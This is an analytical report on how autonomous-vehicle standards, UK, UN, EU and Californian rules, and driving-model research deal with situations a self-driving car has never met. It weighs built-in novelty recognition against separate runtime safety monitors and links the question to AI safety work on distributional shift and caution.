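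The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) sets out ten draft principles, several of which deal with unexpected situations. A self-driving vehicle should stay in control during "unexpected events or rapidly changing conditions", anticipate hazards, and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services and other authorised officials. It should also recognise its own limits, including "the capability of the automated driving system to perform the driving task".

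That last phrase comes closer than anything in J3016 to a duty to recognise novelty. A car can be on a permitted road, in permitted weather, and still lack the capability to handle what is in front of it. On a natural reading, the draft would make the car responsible for recognising this. But the same principle begins with the limits engineers designed the vehicle to function within, so a manufacturer could argue that it refers only to the ODD.

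It is unsettled whether careful and competent driving includes handling the unexpected. In the earlier call for evidence, some respondents listed "adaptability to unexpected circumstances" as a mark of driving that is better than careful and competent. The government replied that many of the behaviours on that list also appeared in descriptions of careful and competent driving, and it proposed that lower standard. If assessors agreed with those respondents, a car that handled surprises poorly could still pass.

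The department also chose to test behaviours instead of setting a numerical target, because British fleets are too small to provide the data for one. Testing behaviours is sensible for common hazards, but examiners can only test the rare ones they have thought of. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

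### The United Nations and the European Union

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The first of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185, will bind the countries that apply it, and the British government expects it to come into force in early 2027. The second, a global technical regulation, is a template that other countries can write into their own law. The United States, China and the EU all voted for the template, according to the forum's minutes, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

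Regulation No. 185 requires an automated driving system (ADS) to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Japan's representative explained that regulators will look mainly at the company's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service, and less at tests with fixed pass marks (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Draft guidance recommends no single method for comparing an ADS with a human driver, and lets manufacturers choose their own if they explain it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

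These requirements are limited to what is foreseeable. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". Whether an event is foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Anybody could foresee that a large object of some unknown kind will one day block a lane, even though nobody could be blamed for failing to foresee a lobster-shaped float. A regulator who insists on the broad description effectively requires the car to handle unfamiliar things, while one who accepts a list of specific objects does not.

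Past rules have tended to rely on lists of events. In UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for level 3 lane-keeping systems, the definition of an "unplanned event" covers things such as roadworks, bad weather and an approaching emergency vehicle. These are familiar kinds of event whose timing is unknown in advance, and the car has to respond by asking the driver to take over. The new regulation also contains lists, including one of animal behaviours that is as specific as those for pedestrians and cyclists.

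When a system can't continue and nobody takes over, the new rules require it to bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains. "Mitigated" is a better word than "minimal", which Koopman thinks can mislead.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), with amendments up to March 2026, sets the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. An annex groups the performance requirements under ordinary traffic, critical situations, the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD), and failures. At the boundaries, the system must detect when a condition of the ODD no longer holds and anticipate exits where it can. The annex has no separate heading for situations inside the ODD that the system doesn't understand.

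A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, suggests why. It distinguishes driver assistance from an ADS by saying that an ADS can "by definition" manage every driving situation reasonably expected within its ODD. Real cars don't always meet that definition, so a rule is needed for the situations they can't manage.

### California and Washington

Since 2018, California has required companies applying to deploy driverless cars to describe the cars' ODD, name the common conditions in which the cars can't drive reliably, and explain how the cars react to those conditions. The requirements that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles set in November for lifting Waymo's freeway restriction are broader, because they cover whatever the cars may meet within their ODD.

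A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also lets emergency officials send a message marking an area as off limits, after which the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. These messages do some of the recognising for the cars, because an official who knows about a fire can alert the whole fleet at once. They suit emergencies that last for hours, but a police traffic break could be over before anyone had drawn the area on a map.

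The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May, according to Inside Global Tech. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would accept independent assessments and share more data. A year later, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the agency asked for comments on the draft UN text. Because the United States joined the 1998 agreement behind that text, it now has to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national rules, or explain why it can't.

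For now, federal regulators deal with the unexpected mainly through recalls. A company has to fix its cars if their failure to recognise a strange situation turns out to be a safety defect, but it doesn't have to show in advance that they can recognise one.

### A flood, a traffic break and a dark signal

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular events. The entries for the human driver, in the last column, are a judgement about what most examiners would accept.

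| Event | Part of the driving task in J3016? | Grounds for fallback in J3016? | A careful and competent driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded lane | Yes, as a hazard | If the ODD excludes it; at level 5, if no driver could manage it | Stops short of deep water or turns back |
| Police traffic break | Yes, as other vehicles' behaviour | Not unless the ODD excludes it | Stays behind the patrol cars |
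| Dark signal | Yes, as a change in who goes first | Not unless the ODD excludes it | Takes turns with other drivers |

The texts agree most closely on the flood. All of the standards would count driving into deep water as a failure, and they differ only in whether to call it bad driving or a missed fallback. J3016 lists flooded roads among the conditions that a level 5 car may be unable to handle, in which case the car should pull over and wait.

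The texts agree on how a car should behave in a traffic break but don't fully specify how it should arrive at that behaviour. Suppose the software detects the patrol cars but can't interpret their weaving. The car hasn't left its ODD and no component has malfunctioned, so neither of J3016's grounds for fallback applies. The car may request remote assistance if it detects that it can't manage, but J3016 doesn't specify when it should detect that. In two of the standard's examples, emergency workers reroute traffic after a crash and a level 3 system hands the driving to a person, but a driverless car has nobody on board who can take over.

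The British and UN approach fills this gap by comparing the car with a human driver. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break and still stayed behind the patrol car, so a regulator could fault a self-driving car that didn't, without having to decide which of its functions failed. But the comparison works best after the event, when everyone knows what the car should have done.

A single dark traffic signal poses no problem under any of the standards or laws, and Waymo's cars crossed thousands of them during the San Francisco blackout. The trouble came from many cars waiting at once for confirmation from remote staff. J3016 defines the driving task for one car, and the "careful and competent driver" test likewise describes one person at one junction. A car that waits a few minutes before crossing might seem merely overcautious on its own, and none of the definitions covers the number of others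 waiting on the same street. UL 4600 is better suited to this problem, because a company that relies on quick answers from remote staff has to defend that assumption in its safety case and could use the waiting time as an indicator.

### Moving the boundary after a failure

After its cars mishandled closed freeway lanes and floods, Waymo first narrowed the ODD. ISO 21448 allows such restrictions as a remedy, and they can be the fastest way to protect people. They also change what counts as the failure. A car that drove into deep water before the change had driven badly inside its ODD, but if the new ODD excludes deep water, the same car has failed to notice that it was leaving its ODD.

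Under J3016, placing deep water outside a car's operational design domain (ODD) does not excuse driving into it, because level 3 and 4 systems are supposed to monitor and enforce their own limits. To do that, the car still has to recognise the water. Suppose a fleet would encounter 100 deep floods a year, and its cars misclassify one in ten as a puddle and drive in. Excluding deep water from the ODD would still leave ten such incidents a year, because a car that misclassifies a flood as a puddle also fails to detect that it is outside its limits.

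Narrowing the ODD helps if it does one of three other things. It can keep cars away from floods. If weather forecasts let the company avoid 90% of them, only one car a year drives into a flood instead of ten. It can also replace a difficult judgement with an easier one. For example, if the ODD excludes all standing water on fast roads, the car no longer has to estimate depth, but it also stops for puddles. Or it can change what the car does once its software has detected a possible hazard. In April, Waymo's software detected water that might be too deep and only slowed the car. A rule that possible deep water lies outside the ODD would have required a fallback.

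Excluding freeways works well because the car can check its route against a map before it sets off, but an event is harder to exclude because it can occur when the car is already on the road. J3016 gives the example of a system whose ODD covers only freeways in good repair and "not under construction". Such a system would have needed to recognise the cones in the Bay Area to determine that it had to stop driving there, and that recognition may have failed.

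The system also has some discretion in determining when it has left the conditions it was designed for. In another of the standard's examples, a car that needs clear lane lines continues through a short stretch where they have faded by following its map or the vehicle ahead, and requests help only if the lines stay hidden for longer. Once it starts a fallback, it may have to drive for a while in conditions its makers excluded. For example, a car that has to leave a flooded road must still steer through or away from the water.

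Manufacturers choose the ODD themselves, partly for business reasons. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) requires the ODD's boundaries to be objective and built from attributes such as road type, weather, lighting and traffic. This rules out an ODD that simply excludes everything the car can't handle. Such a definition would make it impossible for the car to fail inside its ODD, and wouldn't help the car locate the boundary.

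A company could write an objective exclusion for police traffic breaks, since patrol cars weaving across every lane with their lights on are easy enough to describe. But the company would gain very little, because a car that could recognise a traffic break in time to apply the exclusion could stay behind the patrol cars instead.

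## Should recognising novelty be built into the driving objective or added as a separate check?

J3016 and the newer laws do not specify whether a car must recognise that a situation is new. One difficulty is that "part of driving" can mean three things.

- Part of the aim. A car that can't recognise novelty drives worse by the standards we already apply to drivers.
- Part of the training. A model scores better in training if it recognises novelty and reacts to it.
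- Part of the same component. The model that plans the car's path also recognises novelty, so engineers don't need a separate runtime monitor that watches the driving model and can override it.

Recognising novelty could be essential to good driving even though imitation learning hardly rewards it. That would be one reason to build a separate monitor.

### From expected harm to a rule for caution

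The argument that recognising novelty belongs to the aim of driving has five steps.

1. We want a car to cause as little harm as possible, on average, over all the situations it will meet in use, including those missing from its training.
2. The car can usually do something more cautious than carrying on, such as slowing down, stopping or asking for help, and each of these has a cost.
3. The best policy is therefore to carry on only when the expected harm from doing so is lower than the cost of caution.
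4. To follow this policy, the car has to estimate how likely its planned action is to be wrong.
5. That estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, so the car also needs some sign that a situation is unfamiliar.

Step 3 is an old result. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost *c*. According to the version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the system should refuse when

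highest class probability ≤ 1 − *c*

Suppose a car receives a penalty of 100 for a wrong action and 1 for stopping. Then *c* is 0.01, and the car should carry on only when its chance of being wrong is below 1%.

Adding a milder option changes the thresholds. Suppose slowing down carries a penalty of 0.05 and halves the harm if the car is wrong. If *p* is the chance of error, the expected penalty is 100*p* for carrying on, 0.05 + 50*p* for slowing down and 1 for stopping. The car should carry on when *p* is below 0.1%, slow down when it is between 0.1% and 1.9%, and stop above that.

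The penalty for stopping also depends on the surroundings. If stopping in a freeway lane has a penalty of 20 and an error has a penalty of 100, a car that can only stop or carry on should stop only when its chance of error is above 20%. The penalty for stopping is higher when hundreds of other cars have already stopped on the same streets, as in the San Francisco blackout, but a single car can't easily take that into account.

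Step 5 brings in novelty. Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that this is usually missing in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and refusals. For example, suppose police cars start weaving across a freeway, and a car's software estimates its chance of error at 0.05% when the real chance is 20%. The car continues at full speed, with an expected harm of 20, when slowing down would have reduced the expected harm to about 10.

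One could object that a car with accurate error estimates would not need to recognise novelty, because its estimated chance of error would rise in a strange scene and Chow's rule would then be enough. This is correct in principle. The argument therefore strongly supports the claim that a good driver recognises when it is likely to be wrong. It supports recognising novelty only as a means to that end, for as long as models misjudge their reliability in unfamiliar scenes.

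In practice, it is hard for a self-driving car to drive well without recognising novelty. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that when a model should ideally decline to make a prediction depends on how far its probabilities are from the true ones. A car on the road can't observe that gap, but an unfamiliar scene is one of the few clues that it may be large.

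### What training rewards

Rare events barely affect an imitation loss. The recordings used for training also contain few examples of what to do when a driver doesn't understand the scene, because the recorded drivers usually did.

Suppose a model can't distinguish a statue at the kerb from a person about to step out. In 98 of 100 recordings that the model can't tell apart, the object was a statue and the driver continued at 30 mph. In the other two, it was a person and the driver stopped. A model trained to predict a single speed with the lowest average squared error would predict 29.4 mph. But if continuing when the object is a person is given a harm of 100, and stopping a harm of 1, then continuing has an expected harm of 2, twice that of stopping. Many newer models assign probabilities to several possible plans instead of averaging them, but such a model would still assign 98% to continuing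 at 30 mph.

Reinforcement learning can do better because developers choose the rewards. If they penalise a collision by 100 points and a stop by 1, a model can earn a higher score by stopping when it is unsure. However, it learns this only from situations in the simulator, and only if its inputs contain a sign that it should be unsure.

In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model receives such a sign. In the CARLA simulator, their driving agent controlled only its speed and had to cover 150 metres of straight road as fast as possible, behind vehicles that kept braking. The researchers sometimes deleted vehicles from the overhead picture the agent received.

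An agent trained on a complete picture always crashed when the vehicle in front was missing from it. A second agent, trained with missing vehicles but no warning about them, became cautious in general, braking more and staying further back. A third agent also received a signal showing which vehicles were missing. It fell back when the signal showed a problem ahead and closed the gap when the picture was correct.

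A planner can therefore learn to be cautious only when necessary. But even with a perfect signal, the informed agent finished only a third of the runs in which conditions kept changing. A real detector would raise false alarms and miss some problems.

### A planner that looks for disagreement

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built recognition of novelty into the planner. In their method, robust imitative planning, several models learn separately from recordings of expert driving. Each model *k* then gives every possible plan *y* a score, log *q*ₖ(*y* | *x*), which is high if an expert who saw scene *x* would probably have driven that way. In its most cautious version, the planner chooses the plan with the highest value of

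smallest value over all models *k* of log *q*ₖ(*y* | *x*)

When the car has a destination, the planner also favours plans that lead towards it. As in other ensembles, disagreement among the models is the sign of novelty. Here it is measured by the variance of their scores for a plan.

Suppose a car trained only on ordinary crossroads comes to a roundabout. Plan A cuts across the island, plan B turns into oncoming traffic, and plan C follows the curve. With three models, the scores might be as follows (the numbers are invented, and higher is better):

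| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: across the island | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12.7 |
| B: into oncoming traffic | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 12.7 |
| C: round the curve | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |

A car that used only model 1 would drive across the island, and one that used only model 2 would turn into the traffic. The planner chooses C because no model gives it a very low score, so the choice doesn't require an alarm or a threshold.

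To test the method, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in CARLA. The models trained in one simulated town and then had to deal with roundabouts, hills and turns at odd angles, none of which the training included, as well as a busy town. These are the shares of drives that reached the destination without an infraction:

| Planner | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
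|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
| Several models, best score counts | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% | 50.9% |
| Several models, average score counts | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% | 64.5% |
| Several models, worst score counts | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% | 62.7% |

The planner that used the best score also had several models, but overall it did no better than a single model. The improvement therefore came from how planners dealt with disagreement between models, not just from having more models. The margins of error are too wide to show whether the average or the worst score works better.

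Another planner read the true state of the scene directly from the simulator. It succeeded on 65.5% of drives in the busy town, slightly more than any version of robust imitative planning, but on only 5% of the hills and none of the roundabouts. As with PlanT 2.0 in Fail2Drive, accurate information about the scene was not enough to ensure good driving.

The method still failed at more than half of the roundabouts, and in some scenes it detected the novelty but did not recover. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that queries an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold and learns from the answer. Its success rate rose as it received more answers, although the researchers acknowledge that it needs many examples and may lose what it learned earlier.

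They also tried a planner that chose from 64 stored plans. It ran 20 times as fast and did no worse in familiar scenes, but it was not useful in new ones, probably because none of the stored plans suited them.

A more basic weakness is that all the models can make the same mistake. If every model gives a high score to driving between the cones, the worst score will be high and the variance low, so the plan will look safe. This is a real danger when the models have the same design and similar training data.

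CARNOVEL also tests planners on unfamiliar road shapes, which developers can now cover with more varied training. The results are good evidence that a planner can use disagreement among its models, but weak evidence about what such a planner would do at a police traffic break.

### Newer built-in designs

*Mimir* (2025) objects that training and running several models takes a lot of computation. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, avoid this by having one model generate 128 possible plans from the same moment of camera and lidar data. They used the spread of these plans in a simple safety rule, which raised the car's driving score by 1.7% on a CARLA benchmark. The gain is small, and a wide spread doesn't always mean that the situation is unfamiliar to the model. For example, a car behind a parked van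 may have two good plans, to wait or to go round.

In *SUPER-AD*, Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call current end-to-end planners "uncertainty-blind" because these planners treat perception output as fully reliable. Their planner uses a map of how certain the system is that each patch of ground is drivable. The map represents uncertainty from ambiguous or poorly observed scenes, which should help when glare or a parked lorry hides part of the road, but it isn't designed to flag a clearly visible object that the model has never encountered.

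These designs show that engineers can make uncertainty part of planning with reasonable overhead. Neither is a full successor to robust imitative planning, because neither uses disagreement between separately trained models to detect new scenes.

### Training on deliberately unusual examples

Developers can also use uncertainty to make training harder without building it into the car. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had 32 simulated cars learn together by reinforcement learning. All the cars earned rewards for driving well, and half also earned a reward for confusing the three cars nearest to them.

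The researchers measured each car's uncertainty by running its network five times, with different parts switched off at random, and comparing the outputs. The extra reward was the average change in the neighbours' uncertainty from one moment to the next. If they had rewarded the level of uncertainty instead, a car could have earned points by staying near a neighbour that was already uncertain. As the ordinary drivers improved, the other cars had to find new ways to make them uncertain.

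After training, all the cars drove normally. The new model scored 99.12% on nuPlan, compared with 97.97% for a model trained without the confusing behaviour, and 82.39% on Argoverse 2, compared with 78.03%. It had not trained on either dataset. On the Waymo data used for training, it reached its goal slightly more often, but its collision rate was also slightly higher, at 2.25% compared with 1.92%. Marvi and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to failed active attempts to reach the goal, but the result is awkward for a method meant to make driving more robust.

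The uncertainty measure was also a good predictor of failure, as cars with the highest uncertainty failed 14.8 times as often as those with the lowest. But the finished model doesn't calculate its uncertainty while driving, so this design uses recognition of difficulty only in training. Keeping it would mean running the network several times for each decision.

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead uses recorded drives in Singapore to generate examples of what could have happened if the car had acted differently. Models trained with this data scored about as well on 70 unseen scenes in Boston as they had in Singapore. Boston was new to these models, but much of what happens on its streets is familiar.

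All such training is limited because the next novelty may be of a different kind. Marvi and colleagues' confusing cars can cut in or brake at awkward moments, but training with them doesn't include a flooded road or a person holding up a palm at a green light. A fair test therefore has to keep whole kinds of novelty out of training. *The Constant Eye* (2026) does this for appearance, using five altered visual styles for training and another five for testing. Fail2Drive does the same for events.

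### The case for a separate monitor

Long before self-driving cars, engineers wanted to use complex controllers that they couldn't prove safe. A common solution is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three components: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system, a simpler controller that is ready to keep it safe, and a monitor that switches between them. In a self-driving car, the high-performance controller would be the driving model, and the simpler one might only slow the car and keep it in its lane.

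A monitor can be simpler than the driving model because it has an easier task. The model has to find the best path through a junction, while the monitor might only check whether the car could stop within the stretch of road that its sensors show to be clear. Engineers can state a rule like that exactly, test it by itself and sometimes prove that it works.

The monitor can also stay the same when the driving model changes, so some of the evidence that it works still applies to the next release. For example, a separate rule that kept the car stopped while a school bus's stop arm was out would not have depended on the predictions that Waymo's cars got wrong after a software release.

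A monitor that works differently from the driving model is less likely to fail when the model does. Running two copies of the same model gives little protection because both have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or sensors.

The benefit of a separate monitor depends heavily on how independent it is of the driving model. Suppose a fleet's driving models make 1,000 dangerous mistakes a year. If the monitor misses 5% of them at random, 50 go uncaught. But if 300 of them happen because glare has blinded a camera that both components use, the monitor misses all 300 and 5% of the other 700, so 335 go uncaught.

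Separating a monitor from the driving system doesn't by itself make it independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a company has to examine, including shared sensors, power, processors and timing. The company also has to show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the backup controller can then keep the car safe.

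The same paper suggests a monitor that responds directly to novelty. Engineers would give the car a library of specialist models, each tested for particular conditions such as dry or slippery roads. If none of them fit the car's motion, the monitor would switch to the backup controller. Engineers would need to specify the conditions in which each specialist works, but wouldn't have to list the novelties in advance. The paper presents its example of a car reaching a slippery patch as a hypothesis still to be tested.

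### What a monitor can miss

A simple monitor is easy to test largely because it checks only a small part of what is happening on the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checks mainly cover collisions, the edges of the drivable area and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. They don't cover whether the car can still complete its journey or keep out of restricted areas. A Waymo car that drove past a ramp-closure sign on an empty road could have passed all of these checks.

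A monitor for unfamiliar images can't detect which novelties matter without the car's plan. If engineers give it the plan, along with predictions of what other road users will do, the monitor becomes more complex and more likely to make the same mistakes as the driving model.

The monitor and the driving model can also work against each other. If the model starts to steer round a fallen ladder while the monitor triggers hard braking, the car may end up straddling two lanes. Or the monitor may slow the car until the danger seems to have passed, then return control to the model, which speeds up and sets off the monitor again.

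Engineers can reduce such conflicts by letting the two components exchange information. *Synergistic Simplex* cites an earlier design in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. It proposes closer cooperation in perception. This seems sensible, but errors can also spread between the components through each connection.

### Do direct comparisons exist?

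Ideally, researchers would take two copies of a driving model, build novelty recognition into one and add a separate monitor to the other, then run both through the same unfamiliar scenes. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* calls for a similar comparison, with each method running under the same monitor and backup. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison for driving in unfamiliar scenes.

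The closest evidence comes from adding monitors to existing models. In *AutoAgent0*, path checks alone prevented most collisions but didn't raise the success rate. That improved only when the system could also produce a different plan. In CARNOVEL, using disagreement inside the planner raised success in every setting. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the models, scenes and scoring differed, but they fit the idea that a warning is more useful to a system that can change its plan.

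*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) adds a Simplex monitor to a vision-language-action model in the CARLA simulator. The monitor gives control to a rule-based driver when the model's planned path conflicts with the navigation command. An unfamiliar scene therefore triggers it only if the model also plans to turn the wrong way. The rule-based driver also reads the true positions of other vehicles from the simulator, information no real car has.

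On this evidence, a separate monitor is best suited to plain physical mistakes, such as driving at a solid object, for which engineers can write a clear rule. A company can also build recognition into the planner, which makes more sense when the car needs a better plan or when the right response depends on where the car is going.

### Could a car manage without recognising novelty?

To avoid a lobster-shaped carnival float, a car only has to detect something solid in its lane and stop or go round it, without recognising the float as a lobster or even as unusual. Lidar can measure the shape and distance of an object that no training image contains. If those measurements are enough for the car to respond correctly, recognising novelty adds little.

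A self-driving car should be able to handle many unfamiliar objects using geometry alone, including parked cars that close a road for a party. But driving models don't always use geometry well. TransFuser++ had lidar and still drove into the walls in Fail2Drive. This is a reason to check geometry separately, with a rule that training can't override.

But detecting obstacles by their geometry wouldn't have prevented most of Waymo's recent failures. The flooded road had no obstacle in it, the shoulder beside the police cars was clear, and the gaps between the cones were wide enough to drive through. Nor was an undetected solid object the main fault in the recalls over school buses, closed lanes and hand signals. Driving on was dangerous or forbidden for reasons that a three-dimensional map doesn't show.

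Better generalisation might deal with some of these cases. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tested planners on unfamiliar scenes and with random errors in the car's controls. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, remained safe and kept making progress in the unfamiliar scenes, and all its scores stayed above 85 when its controls were disturbed. Two other planners lost about ten points more when the errors persisted over several moments than when each error was independent. A planner can become much more robust without a novelty alarm, at least against awkward traffic and imprecise control.

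Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that generalisation can't be enough. Plaut's example is a robot that has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or unimportant, and the training data is compatible with all three, so the robot can't learn from that data which is correct, however well it generalises.

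Driving recordings contain similar ambiguities, such as whether the warning sign or the cones at a construction site are the reason to change lanes. But a driving model may also have learned from internet text and images that vases are valuable and that cones mark closed lanes. Broad pretraining can therefore settle many ambiguities that the driving data leaves open. Plaut shows that some will remain because the world keeps changing, but not how many or how dangerous they will be.

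### How people respond to surprise

Human drivers seem to recognise the unexpected as part of driving. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a Waymo study, treats a driver's response as a change of belief. For example, the driver expects the car ahead to keep going and begins to respond as evidence against this builds up. Brake lights on that car are surprising on an open freeway but hardly so when it is approaching a red light.

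The researchers examined 36 real crashes and near-crashes in which a driver was closing on the vehicle ahead. All the drivers were unimpaired and watching the road. For each event, people marked when the first surprising evidence appeared and when it became conclusive. Response times fitted the formula

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × (time for the evidence to build up), in seconds

The formula predicts a response time of 0.63 seconds if the evidence arrives all at once and 1.57 seconds if it builds up over two seconds. When the build-up takes longer than about 1.2 seconds, the formula predicts that the driver will start to brake or steer before the evidence is complete. The trend is modest, with a lot of variation between drivers.

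In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) used one model to reproduce when people respond, which manoeuvre they choose and how they carry it out. It did so for a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car failing to give way at a junction. The model gradually accumulates evidence as part of choosing every action, so it doesn't need a separate alarm that takes over from normal driving.

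This is moderately good evidence that surprise is part of ordinary human driving, but not that engineers should design cars to work the same way. A model can reproduce people's behaviour without working as their brains do, and a car can have components that people lack. These surprises are also familiar, since experienced drivers have seen cars brake suddenly. Koopman's dog on a cable leash and Hogan's first traffic break are better examples of novelty, but both are anecdotes.

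The research does suggest a useful signal for cars. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes measures of surprise that could run on board an automated driving system. A simple one is

surprise = −log₂ *P*(what happened)

where *P* is the probability that the car's own predictions gave to the event. An event with a predicted probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10. Cars already predict what other road users will do, so they could compare each prediction with what happens next. A patrol car that weaves across every lane should score highly even though its appearance is entirely normal, which is just the kind of case that image-based detectors miss. The score would be less useful if the car's predictions were so vague that nothing contradicted them strongly.

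### The same problem in AI safety research

AI safety researchers study this question for AI systems of all kinds. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues listed distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it meets in use, as one of five practical safety problems. They wanted systems to both recognise an unfamiliar environment and behave robustly in it.

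Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, separates the problem of detecting that a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain from the problem of acting cautiously afterwards, for example by asking for help. Since a person may take time to answer, the system also has to stay safe while it waits. The separation suits driving well, because Waymo's car at the flooded road had detected the danger but lacked a safe response.

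An experiment Plaut describes shows how hard detection can be even in a simple world. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall. It had learned to go right, much as PlanT 2.0 had learned to change lanes for cones.

The researchers then let the agent ask for help and compared ways of deciding when. Using an ensemble to decide did no better than asking in randomly chosen levels. One of the two best methods was to ask when the agent's most probable action had a low probability. The other was to give the agent a fixed chance of asking at every moment, so the longer it wandered without finding the coin, the more likely it was to have asked. This worked only because running to the wall did no harm, whereas a car that has driven into deep water can't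 benefit from asking a minute later.

Plaut and colleagues also proved that an agent can learn to perform almost as well as a mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. For a driverless fleet, this would mean fewer calls to remote assistants per mile as experience grew. But the proof applies only if the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, which current detectors can't do. A related proof, for agents with no mentor, applies only if declining to act is always safe, which is reasonable to assume for some software but not for a car on a freeway.

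Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for cases in which concepts that worked in one model of the world become ambiguous when the world, or the model, changes. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a continuum. At one end is a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At the other, the system's basic categories no longer fit and the right action may be unclear.

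Most driving examples fall between these. A carnival float is an odd vehicle, but "obstacle" still describes it adequately. The race marshal creates a more serious problem, because a green light normally means that a car may go, and now it doesn't. An image detector may flag little in the scene, since the light, the person and the road all look normal. A car can detect that the link between the light and permission to go has failed only if it represents that link in some form.

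Armstrong's hardest cases, in which people don't know the right answer either, are rare in traffic. Most people who understood what the marshal was doing would agree that the car should wait, so a car that detects in time that it can't interpret a situation can get help from a person.
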